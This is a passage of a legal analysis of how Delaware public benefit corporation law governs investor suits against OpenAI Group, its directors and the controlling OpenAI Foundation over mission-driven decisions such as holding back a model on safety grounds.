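Section 365(b) also protects the directors from stockholder claims. A director satisfies their fiduciary duties in a balancing decision if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" (Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*). Under Section 365(c), if there is no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when a court decides whether the charter shields directors from damages, unless the charter removes this protection.

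The first Delaware decision on PBC directors' duties came only in July 2026. In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.*, Cook (2026) ruled on a dispute at MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower had to show its lenders a cash balance of $17 million by January 31, 2025, and couldn't raise the money. Two of the lenders, which together owned 25.5% of its common stock, offered $20 million the day before the deadline. In return they wanted the right to turn nearly $109 million of debt into stock at $2.04 a share, later raised to $2.25. The last funding round, in 2021, had valued the stock at $15.50.

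The deal would raise the lenders' stake to nearly 85%. Holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote. A committee of three disinterested directors looked for alternatives with the help of its own advisers, then approved the deal without a stockholder vote.

Under *Revlon* (1986), directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must try to get stockholders the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Cook of the Court of Chancery held that PBC directors have no such duty because they must weigh other interests against price. He left open whether a court should still apply a version of enhanced scrutiny and ask if the directors' balance fell outside a range of reasonableness. He dismissed the suit because section 365(b) protected the committee.

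In Cook, the court required the stockholders to allege facts showing that the directors had not met the statute's conditions. The stockholders had complained only that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal, which concerned their financial interests. They had alleged nothing about how the committee informed itself about the other two interests. The court also read the "ordinary, sound judgment" condition as a test for waste, and a finding of waste normally requires that the company received nothing for what it gave.

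Greco and Guarnera conclude in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) that section 365(b) works like a business judgment rule written into the statute. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues likewise expect informed, disinterested boards with a rational purpose to have significant protection. The decision came from one trial judge and involved a company that urgently needed cash, but its reasoning applies at least as well to a delayed product, because directors who may accept a lower price when selling the whole company should also be able to accept lower revenue for six months.

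A decision to hold back a dangerous model would not be waste, because the company might avoid lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers' trust. Investors would do better to argue that the directors were not disinterested. All nine directors of OpenAI Group also sit on the Foundation's board, so they would probably not count as disinterested in a large deal between the two organizations. In a footnote, Cook wrote that a director does not have a conflict merely because a party to the deal chose them. But he noted that the MPower stockholders had not alleged that the lenders' nominees held any position at the lender, whereas OpenAI Group's directors do hold positions at the Foundation.

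Halting a release transfers nothing to the Foundation and lowers the value of its shares. A judge would probably treat the directors as disinterested unless some of them had a private reason to want the delay, such as an investment in a competitor. Owning OpenAI stock would not normally disqualify them, because under section 365(c) it does not create a conflict by itself.

### What protects the Foundation

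The Foundation cannot count on the same protection:

| Source of protection | OpenAI Group's directors | The Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Section 365(b) | Satisfy their duties if informed and disinterested, unless the decision is waste | Not mentioned |
| Safety clause in the charter | Must consider only the mission | Not mentioned |
| Charter provision under section 102(b)(7) | Can avoid damages for carelessness | Not covered |
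| 2025 rule on controllers' damages | Not covered | Owes no damages for carelessness alone |

Section 365(b) may still help the Foundation indirectly. Investors might accuse it of aiding and abetting the directors by knowingly helping them breach their duties. Cook dismissed such a claim against MPower's lenders, reasoning that directors who meet the conditions of section 365(b) have satisfied their duties, so there is no breach for others to have aided. The section 144 safe harbors and charter provisions under section 102(b)(7) only limit the remedies against certain people, so they may not bar such a claim. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) advises PBC leaders and deal planners to keep section 365(b)'s broader reach in mind.

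But a controller also has its own duties, and MPower's stockholders did not sue the lenders for breaching any. The ruling therefore does not decide whether a controller avoids liability whenever the directors do.

The Foundation's duties may depend on who decides to halt the model. If OpenAI Group's board holds back a model after hearing concerns from the Foundation's SSC, the Foundation has only given advice, and investors would have little basis to sue it. If the board wants to release the model and the SSC stops it, the Foundation has made a business decision for the company. Under Laster's reasoning in *Sears Hometown*, a controller that takes over the company's decisions has the duties of a director.

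The Foundation would answer that refusing to approve an unreleased model is like voting no, which Laster left to a controller's discretion because it preserves the status quo. This argument would not work for a model customers already use, since withdrawing it would change the status quo. The argument is also weaker if the committee dictates how engineers must rebuild a model, because that looks more like management than a veto.

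If a court gave the Foundation a director's duties, the Foundation could fairly ask for a director's defenses too, as Fried and Reiter expect. Investors would point out that legislators added protections for controllers to section 144 in 2025 but did not change section 365. The Foundation has the better argument, because it would make little sense to let directors put the mission first and then hold a controller liable for asking them to. Still, the statute's wording favors investors, so the Foundation would be wise to let OpenAI Group's board make the formal decision whenever it can.

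### Whether the safety clause is valid

Section 365 lets directors give profit less weight. The safety clause, as described in the agreement with the California Attorney General, goes further and forbids them to consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest" besides the mission. It therefore excludes two of the three interests that section 365(a) requires directors to balance, namely stockholders' financial interests and, except to the extent the mission covers them, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct.

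The agreement describes the clause as "consistent with Section 141(a)". Under that section, the board manages a Delaware corporation unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. If the charter does, the people it names exercise the board's statutory powers and perform its statutory duties "to such extent" as the charter specifies. OpenAI could argue that balancing is one of these duties, so the charter may set how far directors must perform it.

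Investors have two good replies. First, companies mostly use section 141(a) to give the board's work to someone else, who then takes on the duties that go with it, rather than to keep the work with the board and remove part of its duty. Second, under section 361 of the Delaware Code, the rules for public benefit corporations override the general corporation statute where the two differ. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of others materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter, and it doesn't let the charter excuse them from doing so.

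OpenAI's best answer is that its charter already sets the balance, as the wording of the clause suggests. Section 365(a) requires directors to manage the business "in a manner that balances" three interests, and a company could reasonably do this by letting the mission prevail on safety and weighing all three on everything else. Investors would answer that section 365(b) refers to "a decision implicating the balance requirement", which suggests that directors must balance the interests each time they make such a decision.

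Investors could also call the clause a disguised waiver of the duty of loyalty. Section 102(b)(7) lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. The charter in *CCSB Financial v. Totta* (2023) barred any stockholder from voting more than 10% of the company's stock and made the board's good-faith reading of that rule "conclusive and binding". During a contested election, the directors used the rule to discard votes for their opponents. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the charter could not get around Section 102(b)(7)'s limit by weakening the court's review of whether the directors had been loyal.

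CCSB's directors used their provision to keep their seats, whereas OpenAI Group's directors gain nothing personally when a model stays unreleased. The safety clause also changes the goal directors must loyally pursue, without excusing disloyalty. Similarly, a charter could limit a company to running railways, and its directors would not be disloyal for turning down a profitable hotel. Investors would respond, fairly, that limiting a company's business is different from making their financial interests irrelevant. No Delaware court has decided whether the safety clause is more like the railway charter or CCSB's provision.

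*New Enterprise Associates v. Rich* (2023) shows how far stockholders can give up their rights by contract. Venture capital funds that had invested in the software company Fugue agreed not to sue over a future sale of the company if it met certain conditions. When the sale came, they sued Fugue's directors and other investors anyway. Laster held that such a promise can be valid if it covers a specific kind of transaction and is reasonable in the circumstances. This promise was easier to uphold because the funds were experienced investors who had agreed to clear terms. But he refused to dismiss the suit, because the promise could not protect anyone who had harmed the funds intentionally.

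The safety clause fits these conditions only partly. Microsoft and SoftBank are at least as experienced as the funds in *New Enterprise*, but many employees never negotiated anything. The clause also covers a whole subject and is in a charter, which binds stockholders who never signed it, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the clause is valid. The ruling does suggest that the Foundation could ask large investors in the next funding round to promise not to sue over the delay of a model on safety grounds. A court might well enforce that promise unless the Foundation had meant to harm them.

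A court would probably uphold the clause when directors apply it to a real hazard. It covers a limited subject, investors could read it before they bought, and few judges would want to order directors to weigh revenue against the risk of a catastrophe. If a court did strike it down, the directors could still rely on section 365(b), so the investors might still lose.

However, the clause could make section 365(b) harder to use. The section protects directors only if they are informed, and Cook's reasoning suggests that they must be informed about all three interests. If OpenAI Group's directors refused to look at what a delay would cost, and a court then held the clause invalid, investors could argue that the directors had not been informed. The directors can avoid this by receiving an estimate of the cost and recording that they did not rely on it. Greco and Guarnera recommend that minutes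 show how a PBC board considered each interest, but on a safety issue such minutes might suggest a breach of the clause, so OpenAI's lawyers would have to word them carefully.

### The attorneys general's conditions as a defense

The Foundation could also argue in court that two states required it to put safety first. The Delaware Department of Justice announced at the time that the state's attorney general would not object to the recapitalization, on conditions that included the mission-only rule and the SSC's power to halt releases. California's agreement contains the same terms.

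An agreement that investors didn't sign cannot cancel the duties owed to them, which weakens any defense based on the California agreement. Even OpenAI Group doesn't appear to be a party to it. The agreement defines its parties as the attorney general and the nonprofit, and an OpenAI lawyer signed it on the nonprofit's behalf.

The conditions would still be useful evidence. If a court applied enhanced scrutiny, the Foundation would have to show a proper aim, and keeping a public commitment to two states is one. The conditions would also help the Foundation show good faith because, as Not For Private Gain notes, the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the SSC, for commercial reasons, failed to halt a dangerous release. A judge would be reluctant to hold the Foundation liable to investors for a halt if a state could have sued it for failing to order one.

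Both states' conditions concern safety and security, so the Foundation could not cite them to justify holding back a model for some other reason.

### eBay v. Newmark

Investors who wanted to argue that a company may not put its ideals ahead of their money would probably cite *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the craigslist case. eBay bought its 28.4% stake in 2004 and launched a competing site in the United States three years later. Craigslist's controllers, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, kept most listings free and wanted eBay to leave. In 2008 they took three measures against it as directors:

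| Measure | Effect on eBay | Standard of review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rights plan, or "poison pill" | Discouraged eBay from buying more stock or selling its stake as a block | Enhanced scrutiny | Struck down |
| One new share for every five held, for stockholders who gave craigslist a right of first refusal over their stock | eBay declined and fell to 24.9% | Entire fairness | Struck down |
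| A staggered board, with one of three directors elected each year | eBay lost the votes it needed to elect a director alone | Business judgment rule | Survived |

William Chandler, who then headed the Court of Chancery, admired the two men's wish to serve the public. But he did not accept it as a justification for the rights plan, because they had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken eBay's investment. He rejected the share offer because it gave the two men new shares on terms unfair to eBay. He upheld the staggered board because it treated all stockholders alike and Delaware law doesn't guarantee a minority holder a board seat.

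PBC status answers Chandler's main objection, because OpenAI Group's investors bought stock in a corporation whose charter names a public benefit that its directors must pursue. Cook drew this distinction when he quoted *eBay* on the duty of directors in an ordinary corporation and then explained that the duty is different in a PBC. The safety clause goes further and requires directors to ignore the stock's value on safety issues.

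*eBay* also gives investors less support against mission-driven businesses than they might hope. eBay sued over the three measures but did not ask the court to make craigslist charge for its listings. A decision to hold back a model is more like the free listings than the rights plan, because it affects how the company does business and does not change investors' shares or votes.

Investors could still use the case if the Foundation had OpenAI Group sell it cheap shares on the grounds that a larger stake would "protect safety". They could compare the sale with the unfair share offer in that case. The clause would do little to help the Foundation, because the price a controller pays for stock is not a safety issue.

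### A finished model held back for six months

Suppose OpenAI Group finishes a model and holds it back for six months, which reduces the company's value by $20 billion. The Foundation loses $4.4 billion through a 22% stake, and the other stockholders lose $15.6 billion. Those stockholders' chances of winning a lawsuit depend on the reason for the delay.

The Foundation's case is easiest if tests show that the model gives workable instructions for making a dangerous virus and researchers need six months to build a safeguard. This is a safety issue on any reading of the safety clause, so the SSC may halt the release. Investors would have to show that the hazard was a pretext, perhaps with messages in which directors planned the delay before the tests. They might also have a better argument if the safeguard worked after two months and the committee withheld the model for another four without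 giving a new reason.

The case is harder if the directors hold back a model that is safe to use but could replace a million call-center workers, because they want to give governments time to prepare. "Safety and security" usually refers to accidents, misuse and attacks, and both states' conditions connect the phrase to the development and release of models, so a court would probably not extend it to unemployment. If it did, the clause would cover almost any social effect of AI, and directors would rarely have to balance competing interests.

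The clause covers "all actions and decisions" of the SSC's members, so the SSC might try to bring job losses within it by ordering the delay itself. But the agreement with the California Attorney General also requires the members to be acting "in their capacities as such", and members who made labor policy would arguably be acting outside that capacity. Without the text of the SSC's contract, it is hard to know whether OpenAI Group would have to obey the order.

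The delay could still be lawful if OpenAI Group's board chose it. The company's conduct materially affects the workers, and the board could reasonably think that sudden mass unemployment would not benefit humanity. Under section 365(b), the directors would probably win if they had studied the likely job losses and the $20 billion cost and had no private interest in the outcome. Their defense would be weak if they had relied on the safety clause and ignored the cost, because they would not have balanced the three interests. Section 365(c) might protect them from damages, but investors could still ask a judge to make them decide again. The Foundation would be at greater legal risk if it had ordered the delay, because it could not rely on the safety clause and section 365(b) might not protect it.

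The most difficult reason comes from the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles that is separate from the company's legal charter. It promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" rival gets close to AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will help the rival instead of racing it. OpenAI Group must publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission, but the commitment is not in its certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain concludes that the commitment therefore doesn't legally bind the company.

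Suppose a rival is close to AGI and OpenAI Group holds back its own model for six months so that the rival can proceed carefully. The directors could defend this as a safety decision. The OpenAI Charter commits to stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, out of concern that a race would leave too little time for safety precautions. The directors would need evidence that the rival was careful and that their delay would slow the race. If three other companies were about to release similar models, holding one back might only reduce OpenAI's sales.

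Assisting the rival is much harder to defend. If OpenAI Group lent it 500 engineers and $5 billion of computing without charge, investors could call this a gift of the company's property and argue that it was waste. The directors would reply that the company had received progress on its own public benefit, but no Delaware court has decided whether that counts as something received in return. The safety clause might cover help with testing or security, but it would be hard to apply to engineers who made the rival's products more profitable.

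OpenAI Group could reduce the risk by charging the rival or taking some of its stock in return. Directors with investments in the rival would have to stay out of the decision, because section 365(b) protects only disinterested directors. If the Foundation had already promised to fund the rival's safety work and OpenAI Group then paid instead, investors could argue that the Foundation had saved its own money at their expense. That would be a claim of self-dealing, and the Foundation would have to prove that the arrangement was fair even if its motive was safety.

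## Who could sue and what they could recover

Suppose the Foundation asks OpenAI Group for $10 billion worth of free computing, far more than its programs need, and the directors supply it without a committee or a vote of the minority investors. This would be self-dealing, so the Foundation would have to prove that the arrangement was fair, and it would probably fail. But the law would treat the loss as OpenAI Group's, so an investor would have to sue on the company's behalf, and any damages would go to the company, which the Foundation still controls, rather than to the investor.

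### Direct and derivative claims

A stockholder brings a direct claim over their own injury and a derivative claim over an injury to the corporation. In *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court told judges to distinguish the two by asking who suffered the harm and who would receive the recovery. The claim in the computing example is derivative because OpenAI Group gave up the computing, and investors lost only because their company became less valuable.

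For fifteen years, the court made an exception that let stockholders sue directly if a controller made the company issue it new shares too cheaply, because they lost voting power as well as value. The court ended the exception in *Brookfield Asset Management v. Rosson* (2021). Brookfield, which owned 51% of the renewable energy company TerraForm Power, had bought $650 million of new TerraForm shares at a price other stockholders called unfair. Those stockholders lost their derivative claim when Brookfield later acquired the rest of TerraForm, because only current stockholders can sue derivatively. After the ruling, they could not sue directly either.

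*Brookfield* would apply if OpenAI Group gave the Foundation extra shares or a more generous warrant. In *Kenneth Carr v. New Enterprise Associates, Inc.* (Cetient), Carr accused a venture capital firm of taking control of his company by buying undervalued stock, and sued on behalf of a class of stockholders or, alternatively, derivatively. Under *Brookfield*, his complaint about the stock price would normally be derivative only.

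Investors would still have direct claims if the Foundation interfered with their own rights as stockholders, for example by turning their shares back into capped profit rights, refusing to count their votes to remove a director, or misleading them before a vote. They could bring these claims without involving the board and would receive any damages themselves.

### Getting past OpenAI Group's board

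A corporation's board normally decides whether the corporation sues. A derivative plaintiff must either ask the directors to bring the claim or show that asking would be futile. Plaintiffs usually avoid asking, because Delaware courts treat the request as conceding that the board can judge the claim fairly, and the business judgment rule then protects a refusal.

The Delaware Supreme Court set the current test for futility in *United Food and Commercial Workers v. Zuckerberg* (2021). A judge considers the directors one by one. A director counts as unable to decide fairly if they gained personally from the alleged wrong, face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lack independence from someone in either position. The suit can proceed if at least half the board, or five of OpenAI Group's nine directors, cannot decide fairly.

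In the computing example, all nine directors owe duties to the Foundation, which received the benefit, so a court would probably excuse the plaintiff from first asking them to bring the claim. The overlap between the boards makes it easier to sue, and it also prevents the Foundation from forming a section 144 committee.

The overlap between the two boards helps investors much less when the Foundation halts a model and receives nothing. Investors would then have to show that the Foundation or the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability, which is difficult because the law gives directors so much freedom to put safety first. If they couldn't, the decision to sue the Foundation would rest with nine people who also sit on its board.

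Even after a suit starts, OpenAI Group could appoint new directors to a special litigation committee and ask the judge to let the committee end the case. Under *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), the company must prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably, and the judge may let the suit continue even if it does. Because the Foundation would choose the new directors, investors would have reason to question their independence.

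### What investors can find out before suing

To show futility, a plaintiff needs specific facts about individual directors, and the company holds most of the evidence. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets stockholders inspect some records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Before 2025, judges could order companies to hand over emails if formal board documents were not enough, as Mondaq's *Delaware significantly narrows scope of stockholder inspection of corporate books and records* (2025) explains. Some of these inspections were nearly as broad as the full exchange of evidence in a lawsuit, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025).

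Senate Bill 21, which also created the new safe harbors, limited inspection mainly to formal documents. These include the charter and bylaws, board and committee minutes, materials given to directors for their decisions, recent financial statements, and directors' independence questionnaires. The questionnaires could be especially useful at OpenAI, where several directors run companies that do business with it.

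To get anything else, a stockholder must show a "compelling need" and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential, according to Mondaq's *Dexit strategy Delaware's books and records reset*. A company that keeps no proper minutes can lose some of this new protection, because a judge may order it to produce other records instead.

Section 220 gives investors access to OpenAI Group's records but not the Foundation's. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, so investors could read its minutes only if someone had passed them to OpenAI Group's directors. An investor who suspected that the committee had invented a safety concern might have no way to check before suing.

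Microsoft and SoftBank may have negotiated wider access to company records, as large investors in private companies often do, but an employee would probably depend on section 220. In the Cloudflare case, the committee members' use of Signal was part of the evidence that the committee was too accommodating, and a stockholder can rarely get such private messages under the new rules. An investor who sues quickly for an injunction can ask the judge for expedited discovery, but needs a plausible claim first.

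### The 2% threshold

Plaintiffs who sue to enforce the duty to balance profit and mission must also meet the ownership requirement in Section 367 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. Together, they must own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares when they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

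Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019) mentioned only derivative suits. The current version covers every kind of suit, including individual ones, so investors can't avoid it by calling their claim direct.

At the $852 billion valuation of March 2026, 2% of OpenAI Group is worth about $17 billion. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO* reports that Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in the round and Nvidia $30 billion. The estimates below assume that every dollar invested in that round bought stock at the round's price.

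| Investor | Estimated stake | Can sue over balancing now? | After a listing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 23% | Yes | Yes |
| SoftBank | about 13% | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 5.9% if it has paid in full | Yes, once it has paid about $17 billion | Yes |
| Nvidia | 3.5% if it has paid in full | Yes, once it has paid about $17 billion | Yes |
| Employee with $5 million of stock | 0.0006% | Only with others who bring the total to 2% | Yes |

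The few investors who clearly qualify to sue today have strong commercial reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all sell it computing power or chips. A public listing would allow many more investors to sue, including pension funds and well-paid employees with no such commercial ties.

Section 367 also counts against the view of Jones that a PBC's stockholders cannot complain when the company gives up profit, since the section would have little purpose if nobody could bring such a suit.

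The threshold doesn't apply to every claim. An employee with a single share could sue in the computing example, because it concerns a controller that enriched itself. It is less clear whether the threshold applies to a suit accusing the Foundation, as controller, of wrongly halting a model. The Foundation would argue that such a suit is really an attempt to enforce the balancing duty. Investors would reply that section 365(a) imposes that duty only on the board, so a suit about a controller's own duties does not enforce it. That is a sound reading of the text. But the Foundation would surely invoke the balancing standard in its defense, and a judge might then reasonably require investors to meet the ownership threshold that comes with it.

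### Suing the Foundation

The Foundation is the obvious defendant in the computing example because it received the benefit and has $167 billion in assets. Under Section 144(d)(5) of Title 8 of the Delaware Code, a controller owes no damages for carelessness alone, even without a provision in the company's charter.

Delaware law protects controlling stockholders from damages for carelessness. That protection would do little for the Foundation if it took $10 billion of computing at the other stockholders' expense, because that would be disloyal. It would help more if the Safety and Security Committee misread a test and halted a harmless model, losing OpenAI Group $20 billion. Even if a court found the committee grossly negligent, the Foundation would owe no damages, although investors could still ask the court to lift the halt.

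### Suing the dual directors

Directors have a similar protection, called exculpation, only if the company's charter provides it under section 102(b)(7), as most large companies' charters do.

In *Cornerstone* (2015), Strine, by then Delaware's chief justice, held that a plaintiff who seeks only damages must plead a non-exculpated claim against each disinterested, independent director, even if the transaction calls for entire fairness review. Plaintiffs therefore can't keep a whole board in a case merely because the controller had a conflict.

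OpenAI Group's dual directors would have trouble using *Cornerstone*, because a judge would probably not regard them as independent of the Foundation. Even so, their personal liability would vary. If one director approved the computing out of loyalty to the Foundation, knowing that the Foundation didn't need it, exculpation would not apply. Another director who believed an inaccurate staff report might only have been careless.

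Sam Altman has less protection than the other directors because he is also an officer. The Delaware Code lets a charter exculpate officers, but not in a suit brought by the corporation or on its behalf. If Altman carelessly approved the computing as chief executive, a derivative plaintiff could seek damages from him for that decision, though exculpation might protect him for his vote as a director.

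### Suing directors who sit only on the Foundation's board

Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano would be harder to hold liable, because they owe their duties to the Foundation and attend OpenAI Group's board meetings only as observers. Investors might rely on *USACafes* (1991), in which the Court of Chancery held that people who run an entity that owes fiduciary duties can owe a duty themselves. That case concerned directors accused of taking side payments, and later courts have mostly limited the rule to similar conduct. Kolter and Christiano would gain nothing personally from the computing.

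The other possible claim is for aiding and abetting a breach of duty by OpenAI Group's directors. The Delaware Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in June 2025, when its *Columbia Pipeline* decision reversed a judgment of about $400 million against a company that had bought a pipeline business. The court held that the buyer was liable only if it knew that the seller's managers were breaching their duties and that its own conduct was wrongful.

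Openly arguing that a model was dangerous would be far from enough to implicate Kolter, but emails showing that he and OpenAI Group's directors had agreed to hide the cost of the computing from investors might be enough.

An exculpation clause that shields directors from damages for carelessness doesn't always protect those who help them. In 2015, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld damages of about $76 million against the investment bank RBC for aiding directors who had this protection. An investor could try the same argument against the Foundation, but anyone who can prove that the Foundation knowingly helped the directors breach their duties can probably also prove that it acted in bad faith.

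### Who pays the directors' bills

OpenAI Group can pay its directors' legal costs during a case if they promise to repay any money they turn out not to be entitled to. Under Section 145, the company may also cover a judgment or settlement in a direct suit if the director acted in good faith. In a derivative suit, it may normally cover only expenses, because otherwise it would be paying damages to itself. A director found liable in a derivative suit can't recover even expenses unless the court allows it.

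Companies buy insurance for the amounts they can't reimburse. The Foundation might also be able to cover a dual director who acted in good faith but lost a derivative suit brought on OpenAI Group's behalf. Section 145 lets a corporation reimburse people who serve another company at its request, and its ban on covering derivative judgments, read literally, applies only to suits on behalf of the corporation that is paying. The attorneys general might object to spending charitable money this way.

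In mission cases, the protection that section 365(c) gives directors without a conflict of interest extends to indemnification too.

Investors who sued and lost would not have to pay the company's legal bills, because the Delaware Code bars corporate charters from making stockholders pay the other side's fees in this kind of suit.

### Injunctions, rescission and damages

An investor who learned of the computing deal before it took effect would do best to seek an injunction. To get a preliminary injunction, the investor must show a reasonable probability of winning, harm that money can't repair, and a balance of hardships in the investor's favor. The Cloudflare plaintiffs met this test in October 2026, although Cloudflare has appealed.

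A stockholder who wants OpenAI Group to release a halted model would have a harder time in court, because the judge would have to order the company to act. Courts rarely do that before trial unless the important facts are undisputed, and a six-month delay could easily be over before the trial starts. The judge would also have to weigh investors' lost revenue against any harm the model might do.

Rescission undoes a completed transaction. It would work well for an improved warrant, which a court can cancel, but the court would award money instead for computing that the Foundation has already used, because that use cannot be undone.

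*Southern Peru* (2011) shows how large such an award can be. The mining company Southern Peru had overpaid its controller, Grupo México, for another mining business. Chancellor Strine awarded more than $2 billion including interest, and the stockholder's lawyers received over $300 million of it. He allowed Grupo México to pay by returning shares.

The Foundation might want the same option because most of its wealth is in OpenAI stock. At an $852 billion valuation, paying $10 billion in stock would lower the Foundation's equity stake by about one percentage point and would not affect its Class N control.

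### Who benefits from a $10 billion recovery

Suppose the Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI Group, as it did in October 2025, and pays the company $10 billion after losing a derivative suit over the computing. If the company's value rises by the same amount, the Foundation's shares gain $2.6 billion and the other stockholders' shares gain $7.4 billion.

In a direct suit over an equivalent loss, investors would claim only their own part of it. This table leaves out legal fees and taxes:

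| | Derivative suit | Direct suit |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation pays | $10 billion to OpenAI Group | $7.4 billion to investors |
| The Foundation regains through its shares | $2.6 billion | nothing |
| Net cost to the Foundation | $7.4 billion | $7.4 billion |
| Other stockholders gain | $7.4 billion in share value | $7.4 billion in cash |

With a 22% stake, the Foundation would regain $2.2 billion in a derivative suit, but its net cost would be $7.8 billion in either a derivative or a direct suit. The money it regains therefore does not make wrongdoing cheaper.

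The company receives any recovery from a derivative suit, so directors chosen by the Foundation would decide how to spend the $10 billion, and they could put it into research that investors would never have funded. The recovery also benefits whoever owns shares when the company receives it, including people who bought after the loss, while an employee who has sold gets nothing. In a direct suit, the money goes to the investors who suffered the loss.

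Legal fees reduce the gain. If the lawyers received 15% of a $10 billion derivative recovery, about the proportion in *Southern Peru*, OpenAI Group would keep $8.5 billion, and the shares of stockholders other than the Foundation would gain about $6.3 billion in value. SoftBank's 13% stake would account for about $1.1 billion of that gain.

### Contract claims

Microsoft and SoftBank may find it easier to enforce a contract than a fiduciary duty. A contract plaintiff does not have to prove disloyalty, own at least 2% of the stock or satisfy the demand requirement for derivative suits, and the business judgment rule does not excuse a breach of contract.

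In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Azure cloud services. They have revised their agreement several times since 2019, so a claim would depend on the version in force at the time. If OpenAI Group stopped buying the promised services because the Foundation wanted it to grow more slowly, Microsoft could sue for its loss. A claim over a halted model would be less certain, because the right to use a company's products doesn't necessarily include a right to make it release one.

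Microsoft's claim would be against OpenAI Group, which made the promise. Microsoft could also accuse the Foundation of interfering with the contract, but courts usually give a parent company some freedom to direct its subsidiary's business in good faith. As a stockholder, Microsoft would bear part of any award OpenAI Group paid. If Microsoft won $10 billion, its 23% stake would lose about $2.3 billion in value and the Foundation's 22% stake about $2.2 billion.

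SoftBank's best contractual protection was the right to cut its $30 billion investment in 2025 by $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure, which OpenAI has since done. The announced terms of its 2026 investment mainly cover the price, the payment dates and the conversion of its preferred shares when OpenAI goes public. Delaware courts enforce preferred stockholders' special rights largely as written, so SoftBank could sue if OpenAI refused to convert the shares. But these terms give it no obvious claim if the Foundation intervenes on mission grounds.

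### Securities claims and what OpenAI has disclosed

Once OpenAI lists, investors could also sue over what it told them. Under section 11 of the federal Securities Act, people who buy shares issued in a public offering can recover losses caused by a materially false or misleading registration statement, without proving an intent to deceive. Directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably, but the company can't. The Act also covers those who control the company, so the Foundation could be liable unless it had no reason to know the facts behind the claim.

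Such a suit would allege that the prospectus misled investors, without challenging the Foundation's power to put the mission first. For example, if the prospectus warned that the Safety and Security Committee "might" delay a product, investors could argue that it misled them by presenting a past event as only a possibility, since the committee has already formally requested two delays. Damages would go to the buyers, which makes these claims attractive to small investors and their lawyers.

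Investors in the private company have a narrower remedy. Rule 10b-5, the federal rule against securities fraud, already applies to their purchases, but they must prove that OpenAI intended to deceive them or was reckless.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that OpenAI shared a document with prospective investors in its record funding round that listed its dependence on Microsoft and its unusual structure, a PBC with the Foundation as its parent, among the risks. OpenAI called this a standard legal disclosure and said similar language had been in place for years. An investor who received the document would struggle to claim surprise at the Foundation's control, but a general warning about structure may not reveal how often the Foundation uses its power or what that costs.

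EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asking it to make OpenAI disclose each of its governance risks and the possible financial consequences. Aguilar and Bracy, two coalition members, argue that the SEC should pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI does so. They worry about the SEC's proposal to lighten disclosure rules for large offerings. They also report that California's attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, which a prospective investor would want to know about.

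The coalition campaigns mainly to protect the charity's assets, so it doesn't speak for investors. The disclosure it requests would be useful to them, but might also reduce their chances in court. Someone who bought shares after reading that the Foundation could delay a product for a year, at a cost of billions, would have little basis for a securities claim if the Foundation did so.

In May 2026, ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings carefully because of reported ties between Altman's personal investments and companies that do business with OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). They expect state pension funds to become "forced buyers" once investment funds add the stock. Those pension funds could be among the likeliest plaintiffs, since they often lead securities suits and could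 easily meet the $2 million threshold for balancing claims.

### What investors have done so far

In November 2023, after the nonprofit's board fired Altman, some investors consulted lawyers about suing. Reuters reported that they feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars. No investor is known to have sued.

The investors soon had little left to sue about. Altman returned quickly, and three months later a share sale valued the company at $80 billion, so a loss would have been hard to prove. The old operating agreement also weakened their case. And they would have been suing the organization whose staff and products gave their investment its value, at a time when the employees' threat to leave was already working.

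If the same events happened today, investors could invoke corporate-law duties, but a quick reversal would again leave them little to recover.

A suit against the AI chip company Groq shows that stockholders in AI companies will sue when they think insiders have taken their money. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion in a deal that gave it a nonexclusive license to Groq's technology. Groq's founder and an estimated 150 to 200 engineers moved to Nvidia, and Groq remained a separate company. Kwon (2026), in *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전…주주들 "수십억달러 손실"*, reports that two former Groq engineers, Joshua Rubin and Benjamin Serebrin, sued on October 2, 2026.

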